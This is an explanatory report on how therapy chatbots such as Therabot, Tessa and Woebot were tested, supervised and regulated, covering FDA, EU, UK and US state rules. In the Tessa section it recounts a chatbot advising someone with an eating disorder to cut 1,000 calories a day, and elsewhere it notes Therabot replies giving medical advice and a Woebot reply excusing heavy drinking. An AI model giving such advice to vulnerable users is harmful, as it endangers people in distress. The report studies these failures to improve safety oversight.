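Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group after four weeks. By eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal by a researcher outside the trial team. Anxiety and weight concerns also improved more with Therabot, by about 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks, a large effect by convention. The estimate for weight concerns is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 1.37.

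Dartmouth's publicity led with a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms. That figure compares people with their own earlier scores, so it includes improvement that would have happened anyway. At eight weeks, people on the waiting list had improved by more than half as much as people with Therabot. The difference between the groups, about 3.5 points at four weeks, is the better estimate of what access to Therabot added.

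Even that difference does not separate the effect of the chatbot's conversation from the effects of daily prompts, a research team's attention and the hope that comes with a new treatment. Participants knew which group they were in, and advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have since questioned comparisons with waiting lists. A stronger design gives the comparison group something to use. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ordinary ChatGPT or to assessments alone. The ChatGPT comparison is especially useful for developers who build on another company's model, because it tests whether their product adds anything to that model.

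### Fifteen safety interventions and thirteen corrections

Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies after it had sent them and contacted participants to correct inappropriate ones. A separate model scanned conversations for signs of crisis. When it detected any, the app displayed a flashing button that connected the participant to emergency services or a crisis line, and a member of the care team called or texted them, as Hepburn describes in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*.

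The Therabot trial had escalation but no hard stop. The chatbot kept replying during a crisis, even if the participant refused the team's calls. Jacobson told Hepburn that he would rather people kept using something they were already willing to use, and that cutting them off could do serious harm. He may well be right, but his argument depends on staff reading the chatbot's replies. If nobody does, a suicidal person is relying entirely on the software when a mistake would do the most harm.

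Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct replies, for example when Therabot had given medical advice. Participants sent 260 messages each on average, so if each message got one reply, Therabot sent about 27,000. Staff therefore corrected only about one reply in 2,000, but that was still one correction for every eight people in the treated group. There was also one safety intervention for every seven people, though some people may have needed several interventions of either kind. At those rates, 10,000 users would need about 2,600 interventions over a similar period, or 47 a day over eight weeks.

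The count of corrections is also much lower than the earlier evaluation would suggest. If a tenth of 27,000 replies had fallen short of best practice, there would have been 2,700, but staff corrected only 13. Therabot had probably improved in the meantime, but staff also likely contacted participants only about replies that could do harm, and not about clumsy therapy. Both standards are reasonable, but the same conversations could pass at 99.95% by one and at 90% by the other. Doctronic's two agreement rates present the same difficulty.

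The trial is good evidence that people with moderate symptoms can benefit from a generative chatbot while staff read everything and can phone them. It supports a further supervised pilot but not removing the staff, because staff supervised everyone who used Therabot and nobody knows how the 28 incidents would have ended otherwise. A participant who received bad medical advice and then a call correcting it is not counted as harmed in the results.

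A developer could learn more about unsupervised use from the same trial by asking how many of the 15 safety cases the crisis model flagged before a person noticed them. If it flagged all 15, a true miss rate as high as 18% would still be plausible (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). The 13 bad replies are harder to catch automatically, because a model that detects distress in users' messages isn't designed to flag confident medical advice from the chatbot. Serious harm is harder still to assess. Even if none of the 106 people had come to serious harm, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about 2.8%, and only for people who would have passed the same screening.

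This level of supervision is less work for a small company than it sounds. At 15 seconds a reply, reading 27,000 replies takes about 115 hours, a little over an hour per participant. Covering the nights is more demanding. Dartmouth found that use rose at times such as the middle of the night, and Heinz said the team had to be ready to intervene "possibly right away". A founder who waits until the next morning to read the replies is only reviewing them retrospectively, which falls short of Dartmouth's supervision.

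### What the team has said about release

When the results came out in March 2025, Heinz said that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health. In April, Jacobson told The Dartmouth that the team next wanted a trial comparing Therabot directly with human therapists, which would provide the evidence for FDA clearance and wider availability (*Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson*, 2025). He already thought Therabot was probably not inferior to human therapists.

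That plan is roughly a deployment gate, since it specifies a kind of evidence and has an outside body judge it. But a head-to-head trial would mainly test whether Therabot works as well as a therapist. If staff still read every reply, the trial would provide little evidence about whether Therabot is safe without them. Researchers could test that by randomly assigning participants to have all their conversations reviewed or only a sample, with a rule for stopping early, and counting the bad replies that nobody caught in time. Someone would have to read the unsampled conversations later to count them, so the trial would save no labour at first.

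By July 2026 Therabot was in beta testing, with several trials in clinical settings ending or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). The announcement does not mention the head-to-head trial or any plan to test lighter monitoring. One follow-on study, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists as *Use of a Generative AI (Gen-AI) Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression*, gives an adapted version to 15 people with cannabis use disorder for four weeks. It measures whether they find the app usable and acceptable, and excludes people at moderate or high risk of suicidal behaviour. Its registration does not specify a level of monitoring. Even if none of the 15 had a serious incident, the true rate could be as high as 18%, so the study could not justify less supervision.

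Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the product to market. This gives the two people who know most about Therabot's risks a financial reason to release it. Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (April 2026) credits Jacobson with licensing the technology, recruiting managers and finding funding.

The Valley News (2026) reported that in August 2026 Therabot was still available only in approved studies, and that Heinz could not say when, or whether, it would reach the market. He also doubted that the FDA would ever approve it, because the agency is used to products that stay fixed and Therabot is meant to keep changing. If he is right, the team can't pass the gate it described in 2025 and will have to choose another. Vermont has meanwhile passed a law that, according to the Valley News, requires a licensed professional to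 review AI-generated mental health advice before a patient sees it. This prospective review is stricter than the arrangement in the trial.

Other teams have used less human review. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which staff reviewed only the conversations flagged by automated alerts. The software flagged 8% of participants, staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and no case met the preset criteria for contacting the participant. This arrangement is workable for a small team, but few participants had severe symptoms, and staff who read only flagged conversations will not see what the software missed.

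The largest example comes from Grow Therapy, a network of therapists whose clients can use an AI coach between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), by the team behind the coach, covers 352,649 conversations overseen through automated and human evaluation. The team argues that clinicians cannot review every output at that scale. This is plausible for a company of Grow Therapy's size, since at five minutes a conversation, the review would take about 15 people working full time for a year. Grow Therapy's clients also have a therapist who may notice if something goes wrong, whereas most of Therabot's participants had no other treatment.

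### How Tessa changed

Researchers including Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University, wrote Tessa's content, and a company called Cass operated the chatbot. Tessa led people through lessons on body image using only scripted replies. The researchers chose a script because, according to Futurism, they thought every word mattered with people who might harm themselves.

*NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* describes a 2021 paper on more than 700 volunteers, in which Tessa appeared to reduce the onset of eating disorders, at least in the short term. The article says the volunteers had eating disorders, but this must be a mistake, because a program can reduce onset only among people who do not yet have the illness, and Fitzsimmons-Craft described Tessa as a tool for prevention and some early intervention. The trial therefore tested scripted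 replies on people at risk of eating disorders.

In 2022 Cass changed Tessa's software. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, described the change to NPR as a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature" (WYSU, 2023). The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could now send replies that no researcher had written or read.

Meanwhile, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the US charity that offered Tessa on its website, was preparing to close its staffed helpline. KFF Health News reported that volunteers learned of this in an email on 31 March 2023. NEDA cited legal liability and growing waiting times, while former workers, who had recently unionised, called the decision anti-union (Fortune, 2023). Many people thought Tessa would replace the helpline. NEDA denied this and told Motherboard that Tessa was a separate, rule-based program that followed "predetermined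 pathways" (report kept by the AI Incident Database), although by then Cass had been running the generative feature for months.

NEDA's denial did not change the fact that people looking for the helpline on its site would soon find only a chatbot. These people were more likely to be ill already than participants in a prevention trial. When Faith Fischetti, a helpline volunteer, tried Tessa with questions that callers often asked, it returned unrelated links.

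In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an advocate in recovery from anorexia, asked Tessa for healthy eating tips and whether she could lose weight safely without triggering her eating disorder. Her questions, recorded in Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, were highly predictable for such a service. Tessa's advice to users included cutting 1,000 calories a day and measuring body fat with calipers, according to AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice*. NEDA withdrew Tessa at the end of the month, while it was closing the only staffed service that could have replaced it.

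### Who knew, and which gate would have caught it

Cass made the change, and Rauws said NEDA's contract provided for it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told NPR that the charity "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them (Michigan Public, 2023). Both accounts could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody at NEDA realised that an upgrade could replace the script. Fitzsimmons-Craft seems to have discovered the change only through Maxwell's conversations. She told Scripps News, in a report also in the AI Incident Database, that a bug or "a feature turned on" had allowed replies like ChatGPT's.

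The problem arose after the trial, so the trial could not have caught it, but a gate on changes would have. NEDA's contract could have barred Cass from changing how Tessa produced its replies until a named person at NEDA had seen test results and signed off. If, as Thompson says, NEDA would have refused the change, that clause would have prevented the harm.

A contract helps only if the supplier recognises that a change needs a signature, so NEDA also needed its own way to detect changes. This is unusually easy with a scripted chatbot because every possible reply is on a list. A short program can compare the replies users receive with that list, allowing for details such as the user's name, and alert someone to anything new. It would have flagged Tessa's first generative reply.

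A fixed set of test questions would also have worked. If a tenth of Tessa's replies to questions about weight loss were harmful, someone who asked 29 such questions would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply (0.9^29 ≈ 0.05). Asking them takes an afternoon and requires no access to the software. Reading a sample of real conversations might have worked too. NEDA had a reason to start, because it knew of some problems with Tessa months before Maxwell published her conversations with it.

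NEDA needed a second gate when it moved Tessa to a new group of users. No trial had tested even the original script as a service for people who would otherwise have called a helpline. Scripps reported that the studies had found Tessa "limited in understanding and responding appropriately", a limitation that matters more when the user is in distress than when she is working through a lesson. If NEDA had been cautious, it would have kept the helpline open until it had observed helpline callers using Tessa, and longer if they did badly.

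### Products that keep changing

Forbidding all changes after a trial is the simplest rule, and it would have protected NEDA's users from Tessa's dieting advice, but it would also have left them with a chatbot that often misunderstood them. Cass's upgrade may have been an honest attempt to fix that. Therabot's early versions were far worse than the one in the trial, and a team that could not change its product after a trial could not fix the faults the trial revealed. A developer who rents a model could not follow the rule anyway, because the supplier controls the version.

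One workable way for developers to sort changes is by whether a person can read every answer the change could produce. If Cass had added 20 new scripted answers, Fitzsimmons-Craft could have read and approved them all in a few minutes. A feature that generates its own answers can produce more than anyone could read, so reading a few is not enough and the feature has to go back to a supervised stage. The same goes for a new model in a generative chatbot.

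Therabot may also have changed since its trial. The published trial describes an existing language model that the team fine-tuned, or trained further, on its own conversations. Heinz told the Valley News in 2026 that the team had trained its own model from scratch. One of the descriptions may be loose. If both are accurate, the current Therabot runs on a different model from the one in the trial, and the trial's results apply to the earlier model. The cannabis study also adapts the chatbot, but does so after the first round of interviews and before the four-week test, which is the right order.

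*An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*, a set of slides about Therabot on the FDA's website, recommends that regulators approve purpose-built products with human oversight, an audit trail, monitoring after release and control over model updates. To control updates, the regulator would approve both the product and the developer's procedure for changing it. This would partly address Heinz's worry about fixed products, but it doesn't settle how large a change would require a new trial.

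Users cannot tell from a product's name which version it is, or even who made it. The Valley News found two unrelated products also called Therabot, one of which analyses chat logs for relationship problems. Jacobson has warned that the trial's results apply only to the system his team built. A patient who reads about the trial and searches for the name has no easy way to know that.

### The staged path of Stade and colleagues

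The three stages that Stade and colleagues proposed for therapy chatbots would have slowed both products down. They modelled the stages on the levels of automation in self-driving cars, and wanted developers to establish safety before feasibility, acceptability and effectiveness. Applied to Tessa's question-and-answer feature, the stages would have looked like this:

| Stage | What the AI does in therapy | What Tessa's new feature would have done |
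|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Supports the therapist with tasks such as notes and summaries | Grouped the questions that the script failed to answer, so that researchers could write new answers |
| Collaborative | Drafts material that the therapist checks and adapts | Drafted answers for a clinician to approve before users saw them |
| Autonomous | Delivers the treatment itself | Answered users directly |

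Cass went straight to the last stage in the table. At the collaborative stage, a clinician would almost certainly have rejected a draft that told someone with an eating disorder to cut 1,000 calories a day. Maxwell's questions were so ordinary that the clinician would probably have seen such a draft early. The assistive stage might even have been enough, because if most unanswered questions were about a few topics, the researchers could have extended the script and never needed generative replies.

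Therabot's trial also skipped the two earlier stages, since no therapist checked the chatbot's replies before participants saw them. The trial went well, which is some evidence against treating the stages as compulsory. But the team had put more than 100,000 hours of work into the chatbot and spent two years on safety, and it had clinicians ready to call participants. A two-person company has none of this. Having a clinician approve drafts is probably its cheapest way to find out what its chatbot gets wrong.

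The Therabot trial also exposes a gap in the proposal. Therabot was already autonomous by Stade and colleagues' stages, because it conducted the treatment itself, but it was only at retrospective review in the stages of supervision. Their path describes how much of the therapy the AI does and gives little help in deciding when staff can stop reading its replies, as the Dartmouth team now must. A developer has to track both the AI's role in treatment and its supervision, since a product can advance on one without advancing on the other. Heinz now talks about Therabot accompanying patients through exercises that a therapist has set, which would give it a smaller part in the treatment even if nobody read its replies.

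Small studies can add steps between stages. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review, recommends starting with small trials that collect detailed accounts from users, such as one in which researchers tried a generative chatbot with 26 adults who had eating disorders. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) checked that people awaiting eating disorder treatment found a scripted chatbot acceptable and could use it before running a randomised trial.

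Stade and colleagues assigned stages to whole products, but Tessa needed more than one gate. Its scripted lessons had passed a trial and could reasonably have continued to reach users directly, while the question-and-answer feature, which appeared in the same chat window under the same name, had not passed any trial.

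## The legal route to market for therapy chatbots

Whether a therapy chatbot needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A chatbot intended to treat depression is a medical device, which the FDA normally has to authorise before it goes on sale. Much the same software can go on sale without review if its maker intends it only to help people relax. Most mental health apps have reached the market this way, and the FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative therapy chatbot.

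### Intended use and the wellness exemption

According to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), software is legally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA can infer this intent from the maker's claims, the product's design and how it reaches customers. A disclaimer in the terms of service that "this is not therapy" therefore may not help much if the app calls itself a therapist and opens with a depression questionnaire.

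Congress has excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Under a policy called enforcement discretion, the FDA also does not enforce its rules against some software that counts as a device but poses little risk. The FDA's examples include an app that offers people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" to use when they feel anxious.

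A general wellness product is a low-risk product for healthy living that makes no claim to treat disease, and the FDA does not regulate it as a medical device. Makers may claim to improve general health, including stress management, mental acuity and self-esteem, and may say that a healthy lifestyle helps reduce the risk or impact of certain chronic diseases. The FDA revised its guidance on these products on 6 January 2026. The law firm Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026) found that the revision was not a wholesale change, though some commentators saw it as deregulation. The law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) predicts that any benefit will go to some wearables and sensors, and identifies new ambiguities in the text. For chatbots, the line seems to be roughly where it was, with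 "helps you manage stress" counting as a wellness claim and "treats your anxiety disorder" as a device claim.

The founders' insomnia chatbot counts as a medical device because it coaches patients through a medical condition. Rewriting their website to promise "better evenings" wouldn't change that, because their users would still have insomnia.

That gap between the label and the users was the main point of dispute over wellness products when the FDA's advisers met in November 2025. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which sells the chatbot Ash as a wellness product, argued that these products can stay low-risk under the existing rules. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research charity, replied in effect that the two categories overlap, since a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*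 (Singh, Vecchione and colleagues, 2025) also argued that people's everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates the idea of intended use.

Zuckerman has the stronger argument on safety, whatever the legal position. Tessa's makers wrote it for prevention, but people who were already ill used it. A developer can use a gate to check for the same problem. Before release, the founders write down who the product is for. Someone then reads the first 300 conversations and counts the users who describe a diagnosed disorder or ask for treatment. If at least a fifth of the users do, the company is treating patients and should supervise the chatbot accordingly, or get legal advice about its status, before admitting more users.

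### What the FDA has authorised

By the November meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. It had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices of any kind, most of them on prescription.

Little had changed by autumn 2026. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the agency cleared a device from the company UpDoc in December 2025. The device uses a language model for conversation, but its decisions follow a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises. MedTech Dive nevertheless reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be right if UpDoc had clearance but was not yet selling the device. Neither describes an authorised therapy chatbot,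 and Therabot was still available only in studies in August.

### The scenario put to the FDA's advisers

The FDA had no real product for its advisers to examine, so it gave them a hypothetical one. The *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a patient with major depressive disorder who is often tearful and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software. Her doctor prescribes a chatbot built on a large language model, which she uses alone at home. The FDA then asked how the advisers' answers would change as the manufacturer widened the product's use. The *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the approved minutes, gives a fuller account of what the advisers wanted.

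| Version of the device | Evidence and safeguards the advisers wanted |
|---|---|
| Prescribed to adults with diagnosed depression | Trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list and few exclusions; measures of daily functioning as well as symptoms; the rate of missed safety events; evaluation in steps, starting under a clinician |
| Sold over the counter to adults with diagnosed depression | Mild cases only; results equivalent to supervised use; a reliable check of the diagnosis; long-term safety data |
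| Diagnoses and treats depression without a clinician | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; proven ways to rule out other illnesses; extensive randomised trials; a way to stop or escalate when unsure |
| Diagnoses and treats several conditions | All of this to a very high standard, with several layers of assessment and long-term research |
| Prescribed to patients aged 21 or under | Large, well-controlled trials run by specialists; a design specific to each age group; continuous oversight by a clinician |

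A prescription controls who gets the chatbot, but not whether anyone reads its replies. The advisers wanted the doctor to examine the patient first, partly to rule out causes such as substance use or a metabolic illness, and to agree on a plan in case she got worse. But the patient could still be using the prescribed chatbot at home without supervision. A developer who follows the FDA's sequence therefore needs a second set of gates for how replies are supervised. The advisers' request for evaluation "beginning with clinician oversight" addresses this need.

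The law already sets a gate before over-the-counter sale. A manufacturer has to show the FDA that people can use the device safely and effectively without a prescriber, and a device already cleared for prescription use would usually need a new submission. The advisers' demand for results equivalent to supervised use is stricter than it may sound, because the company has to run a trial comparing unsupervised use of its product with supervised use.

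The cost of that trial depends on how large a shortfall the company wants to rule out. A trial with two equal groups needs about 2σ²(1.96 + 1.28)²/δ² patients in each, where σ is the standard deviation of patients' scores and δ is the largest acceptable shortfall. The values 1.96 and 1.28 give the usual 2.5% risk of wrongly passing an inferior product and a 90% chance of passing one that is equally good. If scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 6 points and the company will accept a shortfall of 2, it needs about 190 patients in each group. A small company with a grant or a university partner could run a trial of that size.

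Showing that a chatbot rarely misses a crisis takes many patients. By the rule of three, a company needs about 300 real crises with none missed to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns among 106 users. Even if each of those was a separate crisis, a company would need some 2,100 users with similar problems to see 300. No two-person company will run a trial that large, so it must either supplement real crises with invented ones, which are weaker evidence, or keep a person on call.

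The advisers were more worried about autonomous diagnosis than over-the-counter treatment. They judged that AI systems could not yet reliably detect suicidal thoughts, assess severity and rule out other conditions. Models have improved considerably since then, but a developer would still have to show that its own product can do these things reliably. The version for several conditions could make more kinds of error. The advisers also feared that poorer patients would be given a chatbot while others saw a therapist.

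### Children and adolescents

The FDA asked about younger patients as a variation on the first, prescribed version. In this scenario "children and adolescents" means everyone aged 21 or under, so a company selling to university students would need evidence from that age group too.

The advisers accepted that many young people cannot get care, and that a chatbot might help a teenager whose parents resist therapy or who fears the stigma. They still wanted much stronger evidence than for adults, with child psychiatrists involved in design and evaluation. They said the device should be built for each age group and may need to work differently as a child grows up. They also discussed limiting screen time, giving prescribers special training, and sending them data from the device. They were strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous use by minors.

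Michael Abrams of Public Citizen went further in the public session and said children should not use autonomous AI therapy until it had proved safe and effective in adults. Starting with adults is sensible for a small developer because an adult trial is easier to run and will expose many of the same faults. Success with adults would still not justify releasing the product to 13-year-olds, who write differently and whose parents may need to be part of any escalation. A company that wants to serve children aged 8 to 17 would need enough cases in each of two or three age groups, which multiplies the cost of the trial.

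### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. The agency says on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. Nobody has to comply with the paper, but it is the best indication of what the FDA may eventually require.

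The FDA would place each function of a product on a grid with two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, taking an action under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. According to Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on this axis and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although the software only supplies words in both cases.

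When a therapy chatbot tells a user what to do, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the answer less directive. A product for patients may rank higher for harm than one for clinicians, because patients are less able to check the output. The FDA would also assess realistic whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling someone what to do. A chatbot that suggests a breathing exercise and also determines whether a user needs emergency help would fall in two places on the grid, which is another reason to give one product several gates.

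Testing would have two parts. The first, benchmarking, means running the finished product through a large set of standard cases without patients. The FDA lists ten things to test, including whether the chatbot escalates in time, whether it reassures people too readily, whether users can manipulate it into leaving its role, and whether it performs equally well across dialects and levels of literacy. Refusing too often and sending everyone to hospital also count as failures. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that companies would fix the scoring rules, the expert judges and the pass marks in advance, which effectively makes benchmarking a deployment gate. The judges, including any language models used as judges, should be independent of both the company and the supplier of the underlying model.

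The second part, clinical confirmation, checks whether the benchmark results hold up in use. The FDA describes five methods: running the product on past patients' data, running it silently alongside care, having trained actors play patients, having clinicians judge real cases, and conducting a prospective study. The agency would not require a prospective study of every device. Actors are probably the best early choice for a therapy chatbot because they can respond to its replies. A small company could pay six actors for a week and learn a lot about the chatbot's worst replies before any patient saw them.

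A company that modifies its product could rerun the same benchmarks and compare the scores. The FDA already lets manufacturers agree on certain future changes with it in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Changes that the model's supplier makes are harder to plan for. The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could detect them, and Innolitics suggests repeating a performance test every night. A team of two could manage this. If the score drops suddenly, the chatbot should return to closer supervision until someone finds the cause.

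Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper gives no help in deciding whether a product is a device, and does not specify how much evidence each position on the grid requires. The firm thinks formal policy could take months or years. Lenz adds that the FDA discusses pass marks without explaining how a company should derive them for software whose output varies. Sample sizes are also unsettled, so a founder who needs a number now will have to choose one and justify it.

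### The dispute over testing before or after release

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a news report from a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two axes but wanted objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. It warned that sharp boundaries would tempt manufacturers to design around the categories. It also asked the FDA not to presume that a product is riskier because patients use it, and to consider whether adequate safeguards come between the output and a clinical decision. That request is reasonable for an app that prepares questions for a doctor's appointment, but a therapy chatbot usually has no such safeguard, because the patient reads the reply and acts on it.

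Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that groups representing healthcare providers wanted developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argued that developers are best placed to evaluate them. This matters for a small developer's deployment gate because a clinician's review may not excuse the developer from that responsibility.

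The FDA's most important question is whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release tests only one version of the model in one population and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Abrams had argued the opposite in November, saying that the FDA too often approves first and looks for problems later, and that a company may then use the authorisation to defend itself when an injured patient seeks redress.

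Innolitics is right that trial results go out of date, as Tessa showed. But monitoring after release finds a failure only after a patient has encountered it. Trading trial evidence for monitoring is therefore acceptable when the risk is a poor sleep tip, but much less so when it is a bad reply to someone who is suicidal. Monitoring also requires the company to keep paying reviewers, and a startup that could not afford a trial may not be able to afford them either. Lenz notes that the FDA has raised this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

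### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already trying a limited form of staged deployment. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot for certain digital health devices. The FDA may hold off enforcing requirements such as premarket authorisation while selected manufacturers supply their devices and collect and report data on patients' results. It planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, including behavioural health.

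TEMPO accompanies a payment scheme called ACCESS, under which Medicare, the federal insurance programme, pays care organisations according to how well their patients do. The devices therefore reach patients through organisations with clinicians. This is closer to the prescribed version in the advisers' scenario than to over-the-counter sale. Most people on Medicare are over 65, so the results will provide little evidence about teenagers.

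A company that joins TEMPO still needs its own gate, because reporting outcomes to a regulator does not establish which outcome would make the company stop. As with Therabot, a clean record under clinicians' supervision would not justify removing that supervision.

### Testing routes in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also looks first at a product's intended purpose, then at how much the software does. Since 2024 it has run the AI Airlock, a sandbox in which small groups of companies work with the regulator on problems such as invented answers and monitoring after release. A company in the Airlock still has to meet the ordinary device rules before it sells anything, because a place there is not an authorisation. Small developers who take part benefit from early advice on which evidence the regulator would find convincing.

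The European Union's AI Act has more detailed provisions for testing. Each member state must provide at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. Small firms get priority and generally pay nothing. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is protected from fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to others. It also receives a report it can use when it later seeks approval.

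The Act also lets companies test some high-risk AI in real-world conditions outside a sandbox for up to six months, with one possible extension of the same length. The company must get participants' informed consent, be able to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions, and protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. As adopted in 2024, however, this route covers the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as education and employment, and leaves medical devices to the EU's rules on clinical investigations, which a developer of a therapy chatbot would normally have to use.

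The original Act gave member states until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running, and its high-risk rules on AI in medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the device rules to as late as August 2028, so a developer should check the text in force before planning around any of these dates.

### Illinois and Nevada

Some American states have ruled out the later stages of deployment. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administration and some supporting tasks, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. A professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

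Since July 2025, Nevada law has forbidden companies to claim that their AI can provide professional mental health care, or to offer AI that they have specifically programmed to do what would count as such care if a person did it. The maximum penalty is $15,000. Utah lets mental health chatbots operate under disclosure and privacy rules.

In Illinois or Nevada, a founder with excellent trial results still can't move a therapy chatbot from prospective to retrospective review, because neither state's law provides a way to lift the ban based on evidence. FDA authorisation might not help either, since it is unsettled how far it would override state rules on who may practise therapy.

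The bans protect residents from untested products such as Tessa's question-and-answer feature, but a person in distress can still open a general-purpose chatbot that nobody programmed specifically for therapy and that may have no clinician involved. Whether the bans make residents safer overall depends on how many of them do that and how well those chatbots respond.

Deployment gates are still useful under a ban. If an Illinois therapist uses AI to draft treatment plans, the developer can require evidence that she catches planted errors before increasing the number of drafts she handles. She should send any approved message as her own, because a chat window in which she only clicks "approve" comes closer to the direct communication that the law forbids. For a wellness chatbot, the gate can test whether the product avoids giving therapy when users press for it. Testers might describe panic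 attacks and ask for treatment in 300 conversations, and a single treatment plan from the chatbot would block its release in both states. The company could then fix the chatbot or withhold it in those states, which requires knowing where its users live.

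## How Woebot, Yara and Ash each decided on release

Woebot, Yara and Ash all offered conversation to people with stress, anxiety or low mood, and each maker had to decide whether to let generative AI write replies that nobody checked first. Woebot Health tested generative replies in a trial but kept them out of its public app, which it closed in June 2025. Yara AI's founders released a generative chatbot but withdrew it in November 2025 because they had come to think it was dangerous for people in crisis. Slingshot AI released Ash in July 2025 and withdrew it from Britain six months later, but still offers it in the United States.

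### Woebot's trial of generative replies

Woebot started on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and led people through cognitive behavioural therapy exercises, using replies that clinicians had helped write. It also had lessons for teenagers on bullying and body image, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The FDA had not evaluated the versions for adults, adolescents or new mothers, according to DiMe's *Woebot Case Study*. The company also wanted to sell authorised treatments. In 2021 the FDA gave its postpartum depression program a Breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but is not an authorisation.

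In October 2023 the company began a two-week trial of generative replies. Campellone, Flom and colleagues randomly assigned 81 adults to a version with generative AI and 79 to a scripted one (*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*). The language model worked inside a fixed sequence of exercises, and software screened every message before the model received it. One classifier looked for signs that the user intended to hurt themselves or someone else. If it found any, the app withheld the message from the model and offered a list of helplines. A second classifier blocked off-topic messages. The developers instructed the model not to diagnose or give medical advice, and a final check searched each reply for banned words.

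The team defined in advance what would count as a failed reply, and an ethics board approved its plan, which included guidelines for stopping the trial. Before anyone enrolled, testers played 42 invented patients and saw no failures. This was weak evidence, because 42 cases without a failure only rule out a failure rate above about 7%. After the trial, two reviewers read each of the 2,207 generated replies and again found no failures.

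If the replies were independent, that result would exclude a failure rate above about 0.14%. But they came from only 81 people, so the upper bound on the share of users who would get a bad reply is 3.7%. The definition of failure was also narrow. When one user said only that they felt hungover, the app answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers noted this as undesirable but passed it, because it was not offensive or off topic and did not give a diagnosis or medical advice. A clinician who treats alcohol problems would probably have failed it.

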